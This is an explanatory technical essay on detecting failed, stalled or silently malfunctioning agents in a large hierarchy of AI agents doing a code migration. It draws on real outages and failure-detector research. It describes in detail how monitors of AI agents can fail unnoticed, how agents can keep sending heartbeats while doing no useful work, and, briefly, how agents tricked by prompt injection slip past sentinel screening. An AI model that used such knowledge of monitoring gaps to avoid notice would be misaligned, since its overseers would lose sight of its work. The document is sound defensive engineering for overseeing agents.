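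The outage lasted almost six hours, according to ThousandEyes' *4 reasons Facebook went down so badly last week*. Two independent paths that are each down 1% of the time would both be down for only 53 minutes a year. A single shared failure of this length therefore causes more simultaneous downtime than several years of coincidental overlaps.

An agent hierarchy can have the same problem as the health check. If every worker stops when it cannot reach the status server, a crash of that server stops all 512 workers. Leases that all expire together have the same effect. Exempting some components from the check partly solves the problem. If a few of Facebook's name servers had kept announcing their routes, the data centres would still have been cut off, but some of the internal tools might have kept working.

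Companies with their own networks could observe the outage from outside. Cloudflare's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* describes the failing name servers as the first symptom Cloudflare saw, but not the cause. ThousandEyes' *Facebook outage analysis* reports that other errors appeared worldwide before the name servers became unreachable and continued for some time after the servers returned. An outside monitor can detect a failure that disables every internal monitor, but it may need several kinds of measurement to locate the fault.

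Facebook regularly rehearsed major failures by taking a service, a data centre or an entire region offline, but it had never simulated the loss of the whole backbone. Before the migration starts, the operator could run a similar drill by cutting the leads' network connection, revoking one set of credentials and stopping a machine, and checking after each step whether the workers' direct heartbeats still arrive. This can reveal shared causes of failure that nobody thought to list.

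### An alarm system that failed unnoticed

The status server can also fail by itself, and this may take longer to notice than an agent's failure. Because agents send heartbeats, silence from an agent suggests that something is wrong. But if the server contacts the controller only when an agent's state changes, silence from the server is normal, so the controller can't tell from it that the server has stalled.

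FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, had this problem on 14 August 2003, before a blackout that left 50 million people without power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. Its operators relied on software that alerted them with sounds and on-screen messages when the state of important equipment changed. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* gives the following sequence:

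| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm arrives, and the alarm program stalls while processing an event |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring utility, AEP, calls about a line that briefly disconnected at 14:27, for which FirstEnergy has no alarm |
| 14:41 | The server that runs the alarm program fails, and its software moves automatically to a backup |
| 14:54 | The backup fails |
| 15:05 | The first of three major transmission lines fails after contact with a tree; the third fails at 15:41 |
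| 15:08 | Support staff finish restarting the main server, but the alarm program stays frozen |
| 15:42 | An operator tells the support staff that the alarms are not working |

The operators took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was in good condition. When AEP called, the operator dismissed the information as inaccurate or irrelevant to his system. Only the alarms and some related functions had failed. FirstEnergy's system was still collecting valid measurements and sending them to other organizations, which therefore had a more accurate picture than FirstEnergy's control room did. A second path helps little if the controller trusts the broken one whenever the two disagree. When a controller receives a report of a failure that its monitor missed, it should check the monitor as well as the reported component.

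The backup server did not help because it took over the alarm program in its stalled state, so the two servers were not redundant for this fault. The restart at 15:08 failed for a different reason. Startup checks confirmed that all the expected processes were running, but the support staff did not ask the control room whether the alarms worked. According to a technical report, *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, FirstEnergy had no periodic check of the alarm program, so nothing would have directly alerted the support staff that it had locked up.

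The alarm failure did not cause the lines to fail, but it left the operators unaware of the failures while there may still have been time to contain them.

### Test alerts, redundant monitors and gaps in coverage

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force points out that an alarm system can also alert operators to its own failure, but FirstEnergy's had no such function. Since a stalled program may be unable to report that it has stalled, part of the check has to run elsewhere. One remedy is a test alert that fires on schedule for as long as the monitor works:

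1. The operator registers a test agent with the status server. Every five minutes, this agent stops sending heartbeats for 40 seconds.
2. After 25 seconds, the server marks the test agent unreachable and sends an alert through the same channel as a real one.
3. A separate service expects this alert every five minutes. If 12.5 minutes pass without one, it calls a person.

This is a dead man's switch for the monitor. It would have revealed FirstEnergy's stalled alarm program by 14:27, before the first of the three lines failed at 15:05. Unlike FirstEnergy's startup checks, it tests the whole route from detecting a failure to delivering an alert. It does not test the other agents' connections to the server. If the operator splits the agents between several servers, each server needs its own test agent. The separate service should also share as little as possible with the status server. If both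 run in the same data centre, one power failure can stop both.

Redundant monitors let the controller keep receiving heartbeats while one monitor is down. If all 584 agents register with two status servers, they send 1,168 heartbeats every 10 seconds, which is still a trivial load. For each agent, the controller should use the latest heartbeat that either server has received. A broken connection to one server then doesn't make the controller suspect that an agent has failed. If one server freezes and still lists every agent as online, the controller can still detect a crash, because the frozen server's heartbeat times stop advancing.

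Each server should build its own table from the heartbeats it receives, since copying a table can also copy a fault, as happened with FirstEnergy's backup. Two servers running the same software may still fail together, because every agent sends both the same messages and a malformed one could crash both. Two different implementations would avoid most such failures, but the operator would have to maintain both.

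The controller should also raise an alarm when there is a gap in monitoring. Gosmar and colleagues apply this principle to "sentinels", agents that screen other agents' messages for threats such as prompt injection. Sentinels send heartbeats too. If one stalls or becomes unreachable, the draft recommends a response such as reducing the permissions of the agents it watches until they are monitored again. The draft has no such rule for a failure of the status server. By the same principle, the controller would raise one alarm about the server and mark all 584 agents as unknown, rather than live or suspected.

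Reducing the permissions of all 584 agents because one server is down would be a worse idea. It would repeat the mistake in Facebook's health check, which took working servers out of service when a connection was lost. Reducing permissions is easier to justify when a sentinel fails, because an unscreened agent may act on an attacker's instructions. If liveness monitoring stops for a few minutes, usually the only effect is that the controller detects a crash later.

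A server that restarts after a failure can falsely suspect hundreds of agents. If it has been down for a minute and compares the stored heartbeat times with its clock, every agent appears to have been silent for more than 25 seconds. The server should therefore wait at least one full timeout after restarting before it suspects any agent.

### Slow monitors

A monitor can also cause false suspicions without crashing. If it is overloaded, heartbeats wait unread in its queue while its timers run out. *Lifeguard* (Dadgar, Phillips and Currey, 2017) describes this problem in SWIM, a protocol in which group members probe each other. When an overloaded member suspects a healthy one, the healthy member can announce that it is alive, but the overloaded member may process the announcement too late.

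Lifeguard extends SWIM so that each member also checks whether it is at fault itself. A member keeps a counter between 0 and 8, which rises by one when a probe fails or when the member has to refute a suspicion about itself, and falls by one after each successful probe. Lifeguard also makes the members that help with an indirect probe reply even when the target doesn't respond. A missing reply from a helper also raises the counter, because the member that asked may be the slow one. A member waits 0.5 × (counter + 1) seconds for an answer to a probe, so the timeout grows from 0.5 to 4.5 seconds as the counter rises. The interval between probes grows in proportion, from 1 to 9 seconds.

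The time between suspecting a member and declaring it failed also varies. It starts at a maximum and falls as other members independently report the same suspicion:

timeout = max(Min, Max − (Max − Min) · log(C + 1) / log(K + 1))

Here C is the number of such reports and K, normally 3, is the number at which the timeout reaches its minimum. With the longest settings tested in a group of 128, a member waits 63 seconds if it receives no other reports, 37 after one, 21 after two and 11 after three. A member that is too slow to process incoming messages does not count these reports, so it keeps the longer timeout. Lifeguard also includes the suspicion in every ping to the suspected member so it can refute the suspicion sooner.

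Dadgar and colleagues tested this with 128 members on one virtual machine. They repeatedly paused up to 32 of them, for between 0.1 and 33 seconds at a time, and counted every declaration that an unpaused member had failed. With the longest timeouts, the results were:

| | SWIM | Lifeguard |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | 339,002 | 5,193 |
| False positives raised by unpaused members | 1,326 | 25 |
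| Median time to first detection | 12.44 s | 12.45 s |
| 99th percentile of that time | 16.96 s | 17.90 s |

Lifeguard removed more than 98% of SWIM's false positives only with the longest timeouts. At that setting it detected failures no faster than SWIM, was slightly slower in the worst cases, and sent about 11% more messages. The paused members had raised over 99% of SWIM's false positives, so in this test the member that wrongly reported a failure was nearly always the one with the problem. With the shortest timeouts tested, Lifeguard detected failures almost twice as fast as SWIM. False positives raised by unpaused members still fell by more than two thirds, but the total fell by less than 2%. Tripling the maximum timeout while keeping the same minimum preserved nearly all of the gain in median speed and cut the total by about three quarters.

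The pauses were artificial, and the researchers work for HashiCorp, whose products use SWIM. They also overloaded some of the processors in a group of 100 separate cloud machines, which is closer to normal use. Four overloaded machines were enough for SWIM to produce hundreds of false positives at healthy members. With Lifeguard, there were no false positives at healthy members until 32 machines were overloaded.

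Dadgar and colleagues say that their rules do not apply directly to a heartbeat monitor with a single peer, but they suggest testing the idea where several such monitors run together, as they do on a status server with 584 agents. The server can also measure its own delays. If a check that should run every second runs 30 seconds late, the server has been slow, and it should process the waiting heartbeats before it suspects any agent.

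### Who watches the last monitor

Every additional monitor can also fail unnoticed. The service that waits for the test alert may crash, and so may a third service that monitors it. Two monitors can avoid an endless chain by monitoring each other. The status server sends test alerts to the outside service, and the outside service sends heartbeats to the server. If either fails, the other calls a person. A failure goes unnoticed only if both are down at once, and the likelihood of that depends mainly on what they share.

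A person can also test the outside service directly. Suppose the service fails once a year and somebody tests it once a day, so that a failure goes unnoticed for 12 hours on average. The service is then down unnoticed 0.14% of the time. If the status server fails once a month, independently of the service, a server failure would coincide with an unnoticed service failure about once in 60 years. But if 1% of the server's failures also disable the service, both would be down together about once in eight years from that cause alone. Moving the outside service to a different provider might make this much rarer, while adding a third monitor with the same weakness would barely help.

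People are poor at noticing that something hasn't arrived. At FirstEnergy, more than an hour passed before anyone in the control room understood that the computer systems were not working properly. Some paper charts there drew flat lines after the servers failed, and the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found no indication that any operator noticed or reported it. In the daily test, the person should therefore stop the test alerts and confirm that the outside service calls, rather than wait for a message.

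For the migration, the operator could reasonably stop at one status server, one simple service at another provider, and a daily test of the whole alarm route. Another monitor would be worthwhile if it removed a cause of failure that the server and the service share, or if an undetected failure would do much more harm than a delayed migration.

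## Detecting the loss of a whole subtree

With direct heartbeats, the status server monitors each agent separately. If all 73 agents in the third lead's branch stop at 14:20:00, the server marks them unreachable one by one between 14:20:15 and 14:20:25, and no single notification shows that the whole branch has stopped. The controller can tell only by comparing the notifications to see which agents went silent, when, and what they have in common.

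### Who falls silent together

| Direct heartbeats show | Likely causes | Next check | Relayed reports alone would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the lead is silent | The lead crashed, or a long call is blocking it | Ask the hosting platform whether the lead's process still exists | 73 silent agents |
| All 73 agents in the branch are silent | Something the whole branch uses has failed, such as a machine, a network link or a credential | Ask the platform about the machines, and probe a few workers | 73 silent agents |
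| 73 agents under different leads are silent, all on one machine | The machine or its network connection failed | Ask the platform about that machine | About 185 silent agents |
| All 73 agents are live, but the lead's reports have stopped | The lead's connection to the controller failed, or the lead is stuck or still waiting for results | Ask the lead for the state of its task | 73 silent agents if the connection failed, otherwise only a missing result |

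When only the lead is silent, the other 72 agents are still running as orphans. The lead's eight sub-leads can help locate the fault. Gosmar and colleagues recommend that an agent report a "call-timeout" to the status server when its call to another agent times out. The server shows this report next to the silent agent's last one. If the sub-leads can still reach the lead, the fault probably lies between the lead and the server. If their calls time out too, the lead has either crashed or stopped responding, and the platform can usually show which.

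A monitor that misreads this pattern can destroy work. TeaParty's *Bidirectional Heartbeat Liveness*, a design document for a system that runs nested teams of agents, describes a monitor that tracks only the lead's output. When a lead produces no output while it waits for its background agents, the monitor kills the lead and every agent below it. As a stopgap, the developers extended the timeout to two hours while background agents were running, but the monitor still could not detect a stalled agent among them. The document proposes a separate heartbeat for every agent, which the developers have not yet built.

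If all 73 agents are silent, the lead's crash explains it only if the other 72 depended on the lead's process or machine. A controller that relies on relayed reports cannot distinguish this case from a crash of the lead alone. HiveMQ's *Monitor Agent Health* describes a commercial platform with the same limitation, because each agent's status depends on regular check-ins from the orchestrator that runs it. When an orchestrator goes silent, the platform marks all its agents "Stale" and keeps their last known status, with a warning that it may be out of date. HiveMQ notes that the agents may still be running normally. Someone has to check the orchestrator to find out how much work is at risk.

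Relayed reports are most misleading when the silent agents run on the same machine but have different managers. Suppose the platform spreads the 584 agents over eight machines without regard to the hierarchy, so that each machine runs one lead, 8 sub-leads and 64 workers from various branches. If one machine fails, a controller that receives direct heartbeats loses contact with 73 agents, all on that machine. With relayed reports, the controller receives an agent's status only if the agent, its sub-lead and its lead are all running. On average, that leaves 7 leads, 49 sub-leads and 343 workers, so 185 agents appear silent, although 112 of them are healthy. One whole branch disappears along with parts of the other seven, which looks like several unrelated failures.

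The controller can compare heartbeats with reports to locate a fault only if the two travel by separate paths. When the heartbeats continue but the reports stop, the agents are up, and the controller can look for the fault in the lead's connection or its task. When the heartbeats of all 584 agents stop but the leads keep delivering finished services, the fault is almost certainly in the heartbeat path or the status server.

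### When silence points to one cause

Two agents can fall silent together by chance, but if four or more do so within a few seconds, they probably have a common cause. That cause may be only a burst of losses on a network link they share. In the earlier example with 1% of heartbeats lost independently, the 25-second timeout produces about 500 false suspicions a day, each lasting about 5 seconds. At that rate, chance alone would put three agents under suspicion at the same moment about once in five days, and four less than once a year.

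The controller should compare when the silences began, because the times when the server noticed them can be misleading. Each silent agent stopped between its last heartbeat and the time its next one was due. If these windows all overlap, a single fault could have stopped all the agents. For 73 agents whose heartbeats fall at random points in a 10-second cycle, the overlap lasts only about 0.3 seconds on average, so the controller can date the fault quite precisely. A lost or delayed heartbeat shifts an agent's window, so it is enough to find a moment that falls within nearly all the windows.

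An agent that declares a long heartbeat interval, such as 300 seconds, still looks healthy 25 seconds after its machine fails. When the controller counts how many agents on a machine are silent, it should therefore leave out those whose next heartbeat is not yet due.

A common cause can also silence agents gradually. Access tokens issued at different times expire at different times, and agents running out of a shared resource may crash one by one over several minutes.

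To find the cause, the controller can group the agents by manager, machine, network, credential, software version and model provider, and look for a group in which nearly all are silent. The live agents are just as informative. A single heartbeat sent from a machine after the presumed time of failure rules out a power failure on that machine. If 70 of the 73 agents are silent, the controller should check how the other three differ.

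This method fails when two groups contain the same agents. If the platform puts the third lead's whole branch on a machine that runs nothing else, the controller cannot tell from the pattern whether the manager or the machine is at fault. Spreading each branch over several machines makes these causes easier to distinguish and prevents one machine failure from stopping an entire branch, but one failure can then affect every branch.

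### One alert for many agents

If each suspicion sends its own alert, the loss of one branch sends 73, and a person who receives them may miss an unrelated one. The controller can group them by their lowest common ancestor, the lowest agent in the hierarchy whose subtree contains all the silent agents. For the third lead and its 72 agents, this is the third lead itself. A simple procedure has four steps:

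1. After the first suspicion, wait 10 seconds, so that other suspicions from the same fault can arrive.
2. Find the lowest common ancestor of the silent agents.
3. If nearly all the agents in its subtree are silent, send one alert for the subtree.
4. If not, divide the silent agents according to the branch they belong to, and repeat from step 2 within each branch.

Suppose all eight workers under one of the third lead's sub-leads fall silent just as a worker under the sixth lead loses two heartbeats. The controller is the lowest common ancestor of all nine workers, but its other 575 agents are not silent, so an alert about "the whole hierarchy" would be useless. After the division in step 4, the procedure sends one alert for the sub-lead with eight silent workers and another for the single worker under the sixth lead.

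The lowest common ancestor of the silent agents shows where in the hierarchy the silence is, but the cause may be elsewhere. When a machine running 73 agents from various branches fails, the procedure would split the silent agents into dozens of alerts. The controller should therefore also try the other groupings, such as by machine, and prefer the one that covers the most silent agents and the fewest live ones. In this example, "machine 5: 73 of 73 agents silent" is clearly better than any grouping by manager.

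Grouping should not discard the individual records. If the third lead recovers but five of its workers remain silent, the alert has to stay open for those five. With direct heartbeats, suppressing every alert below a silent manager would be a mistake, because a worker that crashes while its lead is down would again go unnoticed. This common shortcut assumes that the manager's failure explains all the alerts below it.

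### Agents missing from the roster

The server can report "73 of 73 silent" only if it has a count of the agents in the branch. It gets that count from the roster, the list of agents that should send signals to the controller. An agent that is not on the roster has no timer, so its silence raises no alarm.

Suppose that at 14:19:58 the third lead starts nine extra agents, a sub-lead and eight workers, to speed up its slowest services. Two seconds later it crashes, before anyone has added them to the roster. The controller correctly concludes that the lead has failed, but it counts 72 running orphans when there are 81. Nobody will notice if the unlisted workers crash, and if the controller gives their services to replacements, the unlisted workers and the replacements may edit the same code.

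Whether the nine agents appear on the roster depends on who registers them, and when.

The manager knows which agents it wants and why, so it can record each agent's task and place in the hierarchy. It should do this before starting the agent, because a crash after the start but before the record would leave an unlisted agent. In TeaParty's design, a manager records each agent first. A crash between the two steps then leaves a listed agent that never started, which a monitor can detect because no heartbeat ever arrived. However, TeaParty keeps this record in a file on the local disk, so the record would be lost if the machine failed. In the migration, the lead should send the record to the status server and wait for the acknowledgement before it starts the agent. The tool that starts agents should do this automatically, because a model may skip the step.

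An agent can register itself when it starts. Gosmar and colleagues require registration before any other event, and the server rejects a heartbeat from an unregistered agent with error code 409. In the example, the nine agents would register a moment after starting, even if their lead had crashed. But an agent that crashes while loading its tools, or that has the wrong server address, is never added to the roster.

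The runtime, the software that starts the agents' processes, can register each agent at launch. This catches agents that crash immediately and needs no cooperation from the manager or the agent. However, the runtime has no record of which agent manages which unless the manager provides it, and it cannot detect subagents that run inside another agent's process.

| Who registers the nine agents | If the lead crashes right after starting them | If one of them crashes while starting |
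|---|---|---|
| The lead, afterwards | None are on the roster | Missing, unless the lead survives to register it |
| The lead, beforehand | All nine are on the roster | On the roster, with no heartbeat |
| Each agent | All that start properly are on the roster | Missing if it crashes before registering |
| The runtime | All nine are on the roster | On the roster, with no heartbeat |

Combining these methods is better than choosing one, because each missing step then indicates a different problem. The lead declares each agent, the runtime confirms that its process has started, and the agent sends its first heartbeat. If the lead declared an agent but the runtime never started it, the launch failed. If the runtime started it but no heartbeat came within, say, a minute, it probably crashed during start-up or cannot reach the server. If an agent sends heartbeats but no manager declared it, it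 needs investigation. The draft by Gosmar and colleagues would need an extension to support this, because none of its twelve lifecycle states means "expected but not yet seen".

Kubernetes already does some of this with its roster of machines. According to Kubernetes' *Nodes*, a machine normally registers itself, but an administrator can also add it by hand. If no machine matching a manual entry reports in, Kubernetes keeps the entry and continues checking until somebody deletes it. When a listed machine becomes unhealthy, Kubernetes checks with the cloud provider whether it still exists and removes the entry if it does not. Because this check starts from the roster, it cannot find a machine that never registered. To find unlisted agents, the controller has to check the platform's list of running processes for any that are not on the roster.

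Restarts can also hide a failure. If the runtime restarts a crashed worker under the same name within 25 seconds, heartbeats resume before the timeout and the server doesn't detect the crash, although the worker may have lost an hour of work. Kubernetes can have a similar problem with machines, because it assumes that two with the same name are the same machine in the same state. An agent should therefore send a new run number each time it starts. Similarly, TeaParty's design stores a process's start time to tell it apart from later processes, because operating systems reuse process numbers.

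### Clean exits and short-lived agents

The roster also has to shrink when agents finish. If the third lead finishes its work and all 73 agents sign off, the controller raises no alarm. But if the lead kills its agents before they can sign off, the controller can't distinguish the shutdown from a power failure. The lead should first report that it plans to shut down its branch, so that the controller can expect 73 sign-offs or exits within, say, the next minute.

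A sign-off can also get lost. If the network loses 1% of messages and each of the 512 workers exits right after sending its sign-off, about five will appear to have crashed. In the draft protocol the server acknowledges each event, so a worker can avoid this by waiting for the acknowledgement and resending the sign-off if none comes.

Deleting a finished agent's entry would make it impossible to tell whether the agent had finished or had never existed. In TeaParty's design, the heartbeat file stays in place after the agent exits, with its final status. From this file a recovering manager can distinguish four cases:

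- There is no file, so the agent never started.
- The status is "running" and the last heartbeat is recent, so the agent is live.
- The status is "running" but the last heartbeat is more than 120 seconds old or the process is gone, so the agent has probably crashed.
- The status is "completed" or "withdrawn", so the agent has finished.

The draft protocol allows a server to treat an unreachable agent as offline and discard its live state after a period of silence (it recommends 24 hours). That keeps the roster short, but an agent that crashes over a weekend could disappear from the live view by Monday. The controller should keep each agent's entry until it has received the agent's result or given the task to another agent.

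Heartbeats add little for very short-lived agents. An agent that runs for eight seconds with a 10-second heartbeat interval may register and sign off without ever sending one. If it crashes before signing off, the server suspects it only 25 seconds after it registered, when its manager has probably been waiting for some time. It is simpler for the runtime to report each such agent's start and exit, with an exit code showing whether the process ended normally. If a sub-lead starts 200 quick lookups and the runtime reports 197 normal exits, two abnormal exits and one process still running, the controller has the status of all 200 without any heartbeats.

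### The AWS outage of October 2025

When hundreds of agents fall silent at once, the fault may also lie in the monitor or the network, and the agents may be fine. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes an outage in the Northern Virginia region of Amazon's cloud business that shows how much damage a system can do if it acts on a false report of loss.

At 23:48 Pacific time on 19 October, DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services rely, became unreachable because an automated system had deleted all the network addresses listed for it. Its servers had not crashed. Three redundant programs update these addresses. One had fallen far behind and overwrote a new set with an old one, which another program then deleted as outdated. The slow program had checked that its set was newer than the existing one, but this was no longer true by the time it acted.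 A controller that replaces an agent minutes after suspecting it has failed runs a similar risk, so it should check for new heartbeats immediately before acting.

EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines, keeps a lease for each of its physical servers. A management program renews each lease by checking the server's state every few minutes. These checks failed because they needed DynamoDB, which was unavailable, and the leases gradually expired over the next two and a half hours. Virtual machines that were already running were unaffected. But EC2 does not place new virtual machines on a server without a lease, so it reported "insufficient capacity" even though it had plenty of working servers.

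DynamoDB was back at 02:25, and the management program began to set up new leases. It had so many servers to handle that attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. The program was busy but made no progress, a state AWS calls "congestive collapse". AWS had no established procedure for this. At 04:14 engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting some of the program's machines, which emptied the queues. By 05:28, three hours after DynamoDB recovered, every server had a lease again.

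The same thing could happen to a status server. Suppose it can register 20 agents a second, handles requests in the order they arrive, and all 584 agents try to register at once after an outage. Each agent abandons its request after 10 seconds and sends another. In the first 10 seconds, 200 agents succeed. The other 384 send new requests, which join the queue behind their 384 abandoned ones. The server needs 19 seconds to work through the abandoned requests, and by then the agents have abandoned the new ones too. The queue keeps growing, because agents add 384 requests every 10 seconds and the server handles only 200. Every request it reaches has already been abandoned, so no more agents succeed. The server could avoid this by dropping requests more than 10 seconds old. Alternatively, each agent could wait a random time of up to a minute before registering, which would reduce the load to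 about 10 requests a second.

AWS's health checks then made things worse. Its network load balancers spread incoming traffic over many machines and remove any that fail a health check. After the lease problem, there was a large backlog of network settings for new virtual machines, and the health-check system put new machines into service before their settings had arrived. Checks sometimes failed even though the machines were healthy, then passed again, so the system kept removing machines and putting them back. This extra work overloaded the health-check system, which delayed the checks and triggered an automatic move of traffic away from entire zones (groups of data centres within a region). Some applications did not have enough capacity left to handle their traffic. At 09:36 engineers switched off this automatic failover, which returned all the healthy machines to service and ended the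 connection errors.

From 07:04 the failed checks also caused automation to terminate machines behind Lambda, a service that runs customers' code. Since new virtual machines were still hard to start, this left parts of Lambda short of capacity. Terminating a healthy machine is much harder to reverse than removing it from a list, particularly when the fault that caused the false alarm also prevents a replacement.

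AWS said it would limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed checks trigger a move between zones. It also planned to test lease recovery at scale and to limit incoming work based on queue length.

### Limits on reactions to mass silence

Several widely used systems already limit how they react when many components fail their checks at once.

Kubernetes moves work off silent machines, which it calls eviction. After its usual five-minute wait, it evicts work from at most one machine every 10 seconds by default. If at least 55% of the machines in a zone are unhealthy, it slows to one machine every 100 seconds, or stops evicting in clusters of 50 machines or fewer. If every machine in a zone is unhealthy but other zones are working, it returns to the normal rate, because the work can move to the healthy zones. If every machine in every zone is unhealthy, it treats this as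 a failure of its own connection to them and evicts nothing.

Eureka, a service registry from Netflix, lists the copies of each program that can receive requests, and each copy renews its entry by sending heartbeats. Baeldung, a programming tutorial site, describes Eureka's "self-preservation" mode, in which it stops removing entries if too few heartbeats arrive overall and resumes when the rate recovers. *The Mystery of Eureka Self-Preservation* explains that Eureka compares the heartbeats of the last minute with an expected number, which it recalculates every 15 minutes. By default, the mode starts when heartbeats fall below 85% of that number. The 584 agents would normally send 3,504 heartbeats a minute, so the mode would start below about 2,980. Losing one lead's branch leaves 87.5% of the heartbeats, so Eureka would still remove those 73 entries, but it would remove none if 15 more agents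 fell silent.

This rule works poorly for small groups. On a plain 85% threshold, one silent agent out of six stops all removals. In *Instances not being removed from Eureka* (2013), a user complained that a terminated program stayed on the list for hours, and someone replying from a Netflix address suggested that self-preservation mode was the likely reason. Deliberate shutdowns can also trigger this mode. *Eureka cluster in weird state after dynamically disabling self preservation mode* (Partheniadis, 2014) reports that both of the user's Eureka servers entered it after he shut down all the registered services.

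Load balancers have a more drastic version. According to AWS's *Health checks for Application Load Balancer target groups*, an Application Load Balancer checks each machine every 30 seconds by default and stops sending it requests after two failures in a row. If all the machines fail, the load balancer "fails open", meaning it ignores the checks and sends requests to all of them. This is better than rejecting every request, because some of the machines may be working. But a single healthy machine prevents it from failing open, and AWS's *Troubleshoot your Network Load Balancer* notes the same for network load balancers. If a faulty check wrongly failed 511 of 512 machines, the last one would receive all the traffic.

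Operators can set a higher threshold. AWS's *Target groups for your Application Load Balancers* gives an example with two zones of ten machines each and a threshold of 50%. If six machines fail in one zone, leaving 40% healthy, the load balancer directs new connections to the other zone. It spreads any requests that still reach the affected zone over all ten of its machines, so that the four healthy ones are not overloaded. This percentage threshold is off by default.

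The defaults differ so much that the same event leads to different reactions. Suppose two leads' branches fall silent, which is 146 of the 584 agents, or 25%. The table treats each agent as a machine in a single zone:

| System | Default trigger | What it then does | Reaction to 146 silent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes | 55% of a zone unhealthy | Evicts more slowly or not at all | Evicts at the normal rate, which takes about 24 minutes |
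| Eureka | Less than 85% of expected heartbeats | Removes no entries | Removes none |
| AWS load balancers | No healthy machines left | Sends requests to all | Sends requests only to the other 438 |

All these limits delay recovery when most of the agents really have crashed, because a real mass failure can produce the same pattern as a false one. How much delay is acceptable depends on how much harm each mistake does. Waiting ten minutes after a real loss of 146 agents makes the migration finish a little later, whereas replacing 146 healthy agents may discard many hours of work and put two agents on each service.

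The controller should limit its reaction to suspected failures, as Kubernetes does, but still record each suspicion. Eureka's self-preservation mode is less suitable for monitoring because it keeps crashed programs on the list of available ones.

For the migration, the operator could let the controller replace failed agents automatically as long as no more than 20% of the 584 agents, or 116, are silent. This limit allows for the loss of one lead's branch but not two. Above it, the controller would start no more replacements, keep all the silent agents marked as suspected, and check whether the status server still detects its test agent. It would also probe a few silent agents in each branch and check whether finished services are still arriving. If the probes fail but the server still detects the test agent, the loss is probably real, and a person can authorize the replacements.

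## Agents that send heartbeats but do no useful work

Timeouts and rosters help the controller find agents that have gone silent, but an agent can send every heartbeat on time while making no progress on its task. Suppose four of the 512 workers are in different states at 15:00, though the status server lists all four as live. One is migrating its service normally. Another has been waiting since 14:10 for a tool call that will never return. A third keeps running the same failing test. The fourth has delivered its service, but half of the new code is wrong.

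| Worker | Heartbeats | Completed steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | On time | Rising | Correct, once it arrives |
| Stalled on one call | On time | Constant | None |
| Stalled in a loop | On time | Rising | None |
| Producing bad work | On time | Rising | Arrives, but is wrong |

Heartbeats don't show whether an agent is working, stalled, or producing bad work. Counting completed steps reveals a worker stuck on a hung call, but somebody has to compare a worker's output with its task to find out whether it is looping or writing the wrong code.

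### Gray failure

A system has a gray failure when at least one application that uses it observes a problem but the system's own monitor observes none. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Gray Failure*, call this "differential observability" and use it to define the term. In their simplest example, the part of a program that handles requests is stuck while the part that sends heartbeats still runs. In their experience with Azure, Microsoft's cloud, gray failures were behind most incidents.

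In the migration, the status server is the monitor, and the sub-lead that needs a worker's result is the application:

| | Sub-lead observes no problem | Sub-lead observes a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Server lists the worker as healthy | No failure, or one that has no effect yet | Gray failure |
| Server lists the worker as failed | Early warning or false alarm | A failure that both can see, such as a crash |

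A fault often moves through this table over time. A memory leak has no effect at first, then slows the program down, and finally crashes it. The monitor reacts only after the crash. Similarly, a worker's context could fill up with outdated material over several hours, and its answers would get worse long before any call returned an error.

In one of the Azure cases, some virtual machines had lost most of their network connectivity, for example because of a faulty driver. Their heartbeats still arrived, because a program on the host machine collected them locally and forwarded them. The monitor detected no problem, and recovery didn't begin until a customer complained. A heartbeat path that is independent of the reporting hierarchy has the same weakness, because the more independent it is, the less it tests the connections that the work uses. The controller therefore also needs evidence from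 the working path, such as the arrival of results.

Gray failures also spread more widely than crashes, because nobody routes work around them. Huang and colleagues consider a request that fans out to m servers through n switches. The chance that it passes through one particular switch is

1 − ((n − 1)/n)^m

Suppose the platform spreads the workers at random over eight machines, and one machine runs very slowly but still sends heartbeats. A sub-lead with 8 workers has a 1 − (7/8)⁸ ≈ 66% chance of having at least one on that machine. For a lead with 64 workers, the chance is 99.98%, so one slow machine would delay practically every such lead that waits for all its results.

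The definition requires somebody to notice the problem, which leaves a gap that matters for AI agents. If the wrong code passes its tests and the sub-lead accepts it, neither the sub-lead nor the server observes a failure, so the worker belongs in the top left cell of the table. *MeshHeal* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by defining gray failure relative to the agent's normal ability. An agent has a gray failure if it still responds correctly at the protocol level but has become persistently worse at some tasks. The paper lists possible causes such as an overflowing context, stale memory, a broken tool or a change in the model behind the agent. A single wrong answer does not count, since healthy agents also make mistakes.

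### Callers as observers

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2018) argue in *Capturing and Enhancing In Situ System Observability for Failure Detection* that failure detectors should use what the callers of a failing component see. A caller whose request times out normally writes the error to its own log and tries again, so the evidence stays with the caller. Their system, Panorama, makes the caller report the error by adding a reporting call to the caller's error-handling code (Huang and Li, 2024, *Gray Failure*, conference talk).

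According to a reader's notes on *Capturing and Enhancing In Situ System Observability for Failure Detection* (OSDI 2018), Panorama groups conflicting reports by context, roughly the kind of operation the caller attempted, and gives more weight to recent ones. It judges a component unhealthy in a context if the latest report is negative or if positive reports are not a strict majority, so four successes and four timeouts would count as unhealthy. Separate contexts are useful for agents too, because a lead may answer its sub-leads' questions promptly but fail whenever one of them submits a result, and a single overall verdict could hide this.

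Panorama has more difficulty detecting failures when callers and components interact indirectly. If a sub-lead puts tasks in a queue and a worker collects them, a successful request shows only that the queue is working. The sub-lead learns nothing about the worker until a result is overdue.

The Agent Status Protocol, proposed by Gosmar and colleagues, gives callers less authority. A peer's report of repeated timeouts does not replace the agent's own statement that it is healthy, although observers should highlight the disagreement. This caution is reasonable because a slow caller may be causing the timeouts itself, as overloaded group members did in the Lifeguard experiments. Somebody still has to resolve the disagreement, and a controller could do so by applying a majority rule like Panorama's to the eight sub-leads' reports about their lead.

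In a hierarchy, managers are well placed to observe the agents below them, and sub-leads can observe their lead. But callers reliably notice only errors and delays, so when a worker promptly returns plausible but wrong code, its sub-lead has no error to report.

### A progress counter and a stall threshold

Heartbeats sent from the main work loop, as the draft Agent Status Protocol recommends, stop when the loop stops. But they continue if the loop keeps running while it waits for a call that never returns. The draft adds an optional counter for this case. For a migration worker, it would work as follows:

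1. The worker registers with a heartbeat interval of 10 seconds and a stall threshold of 13 minutes.
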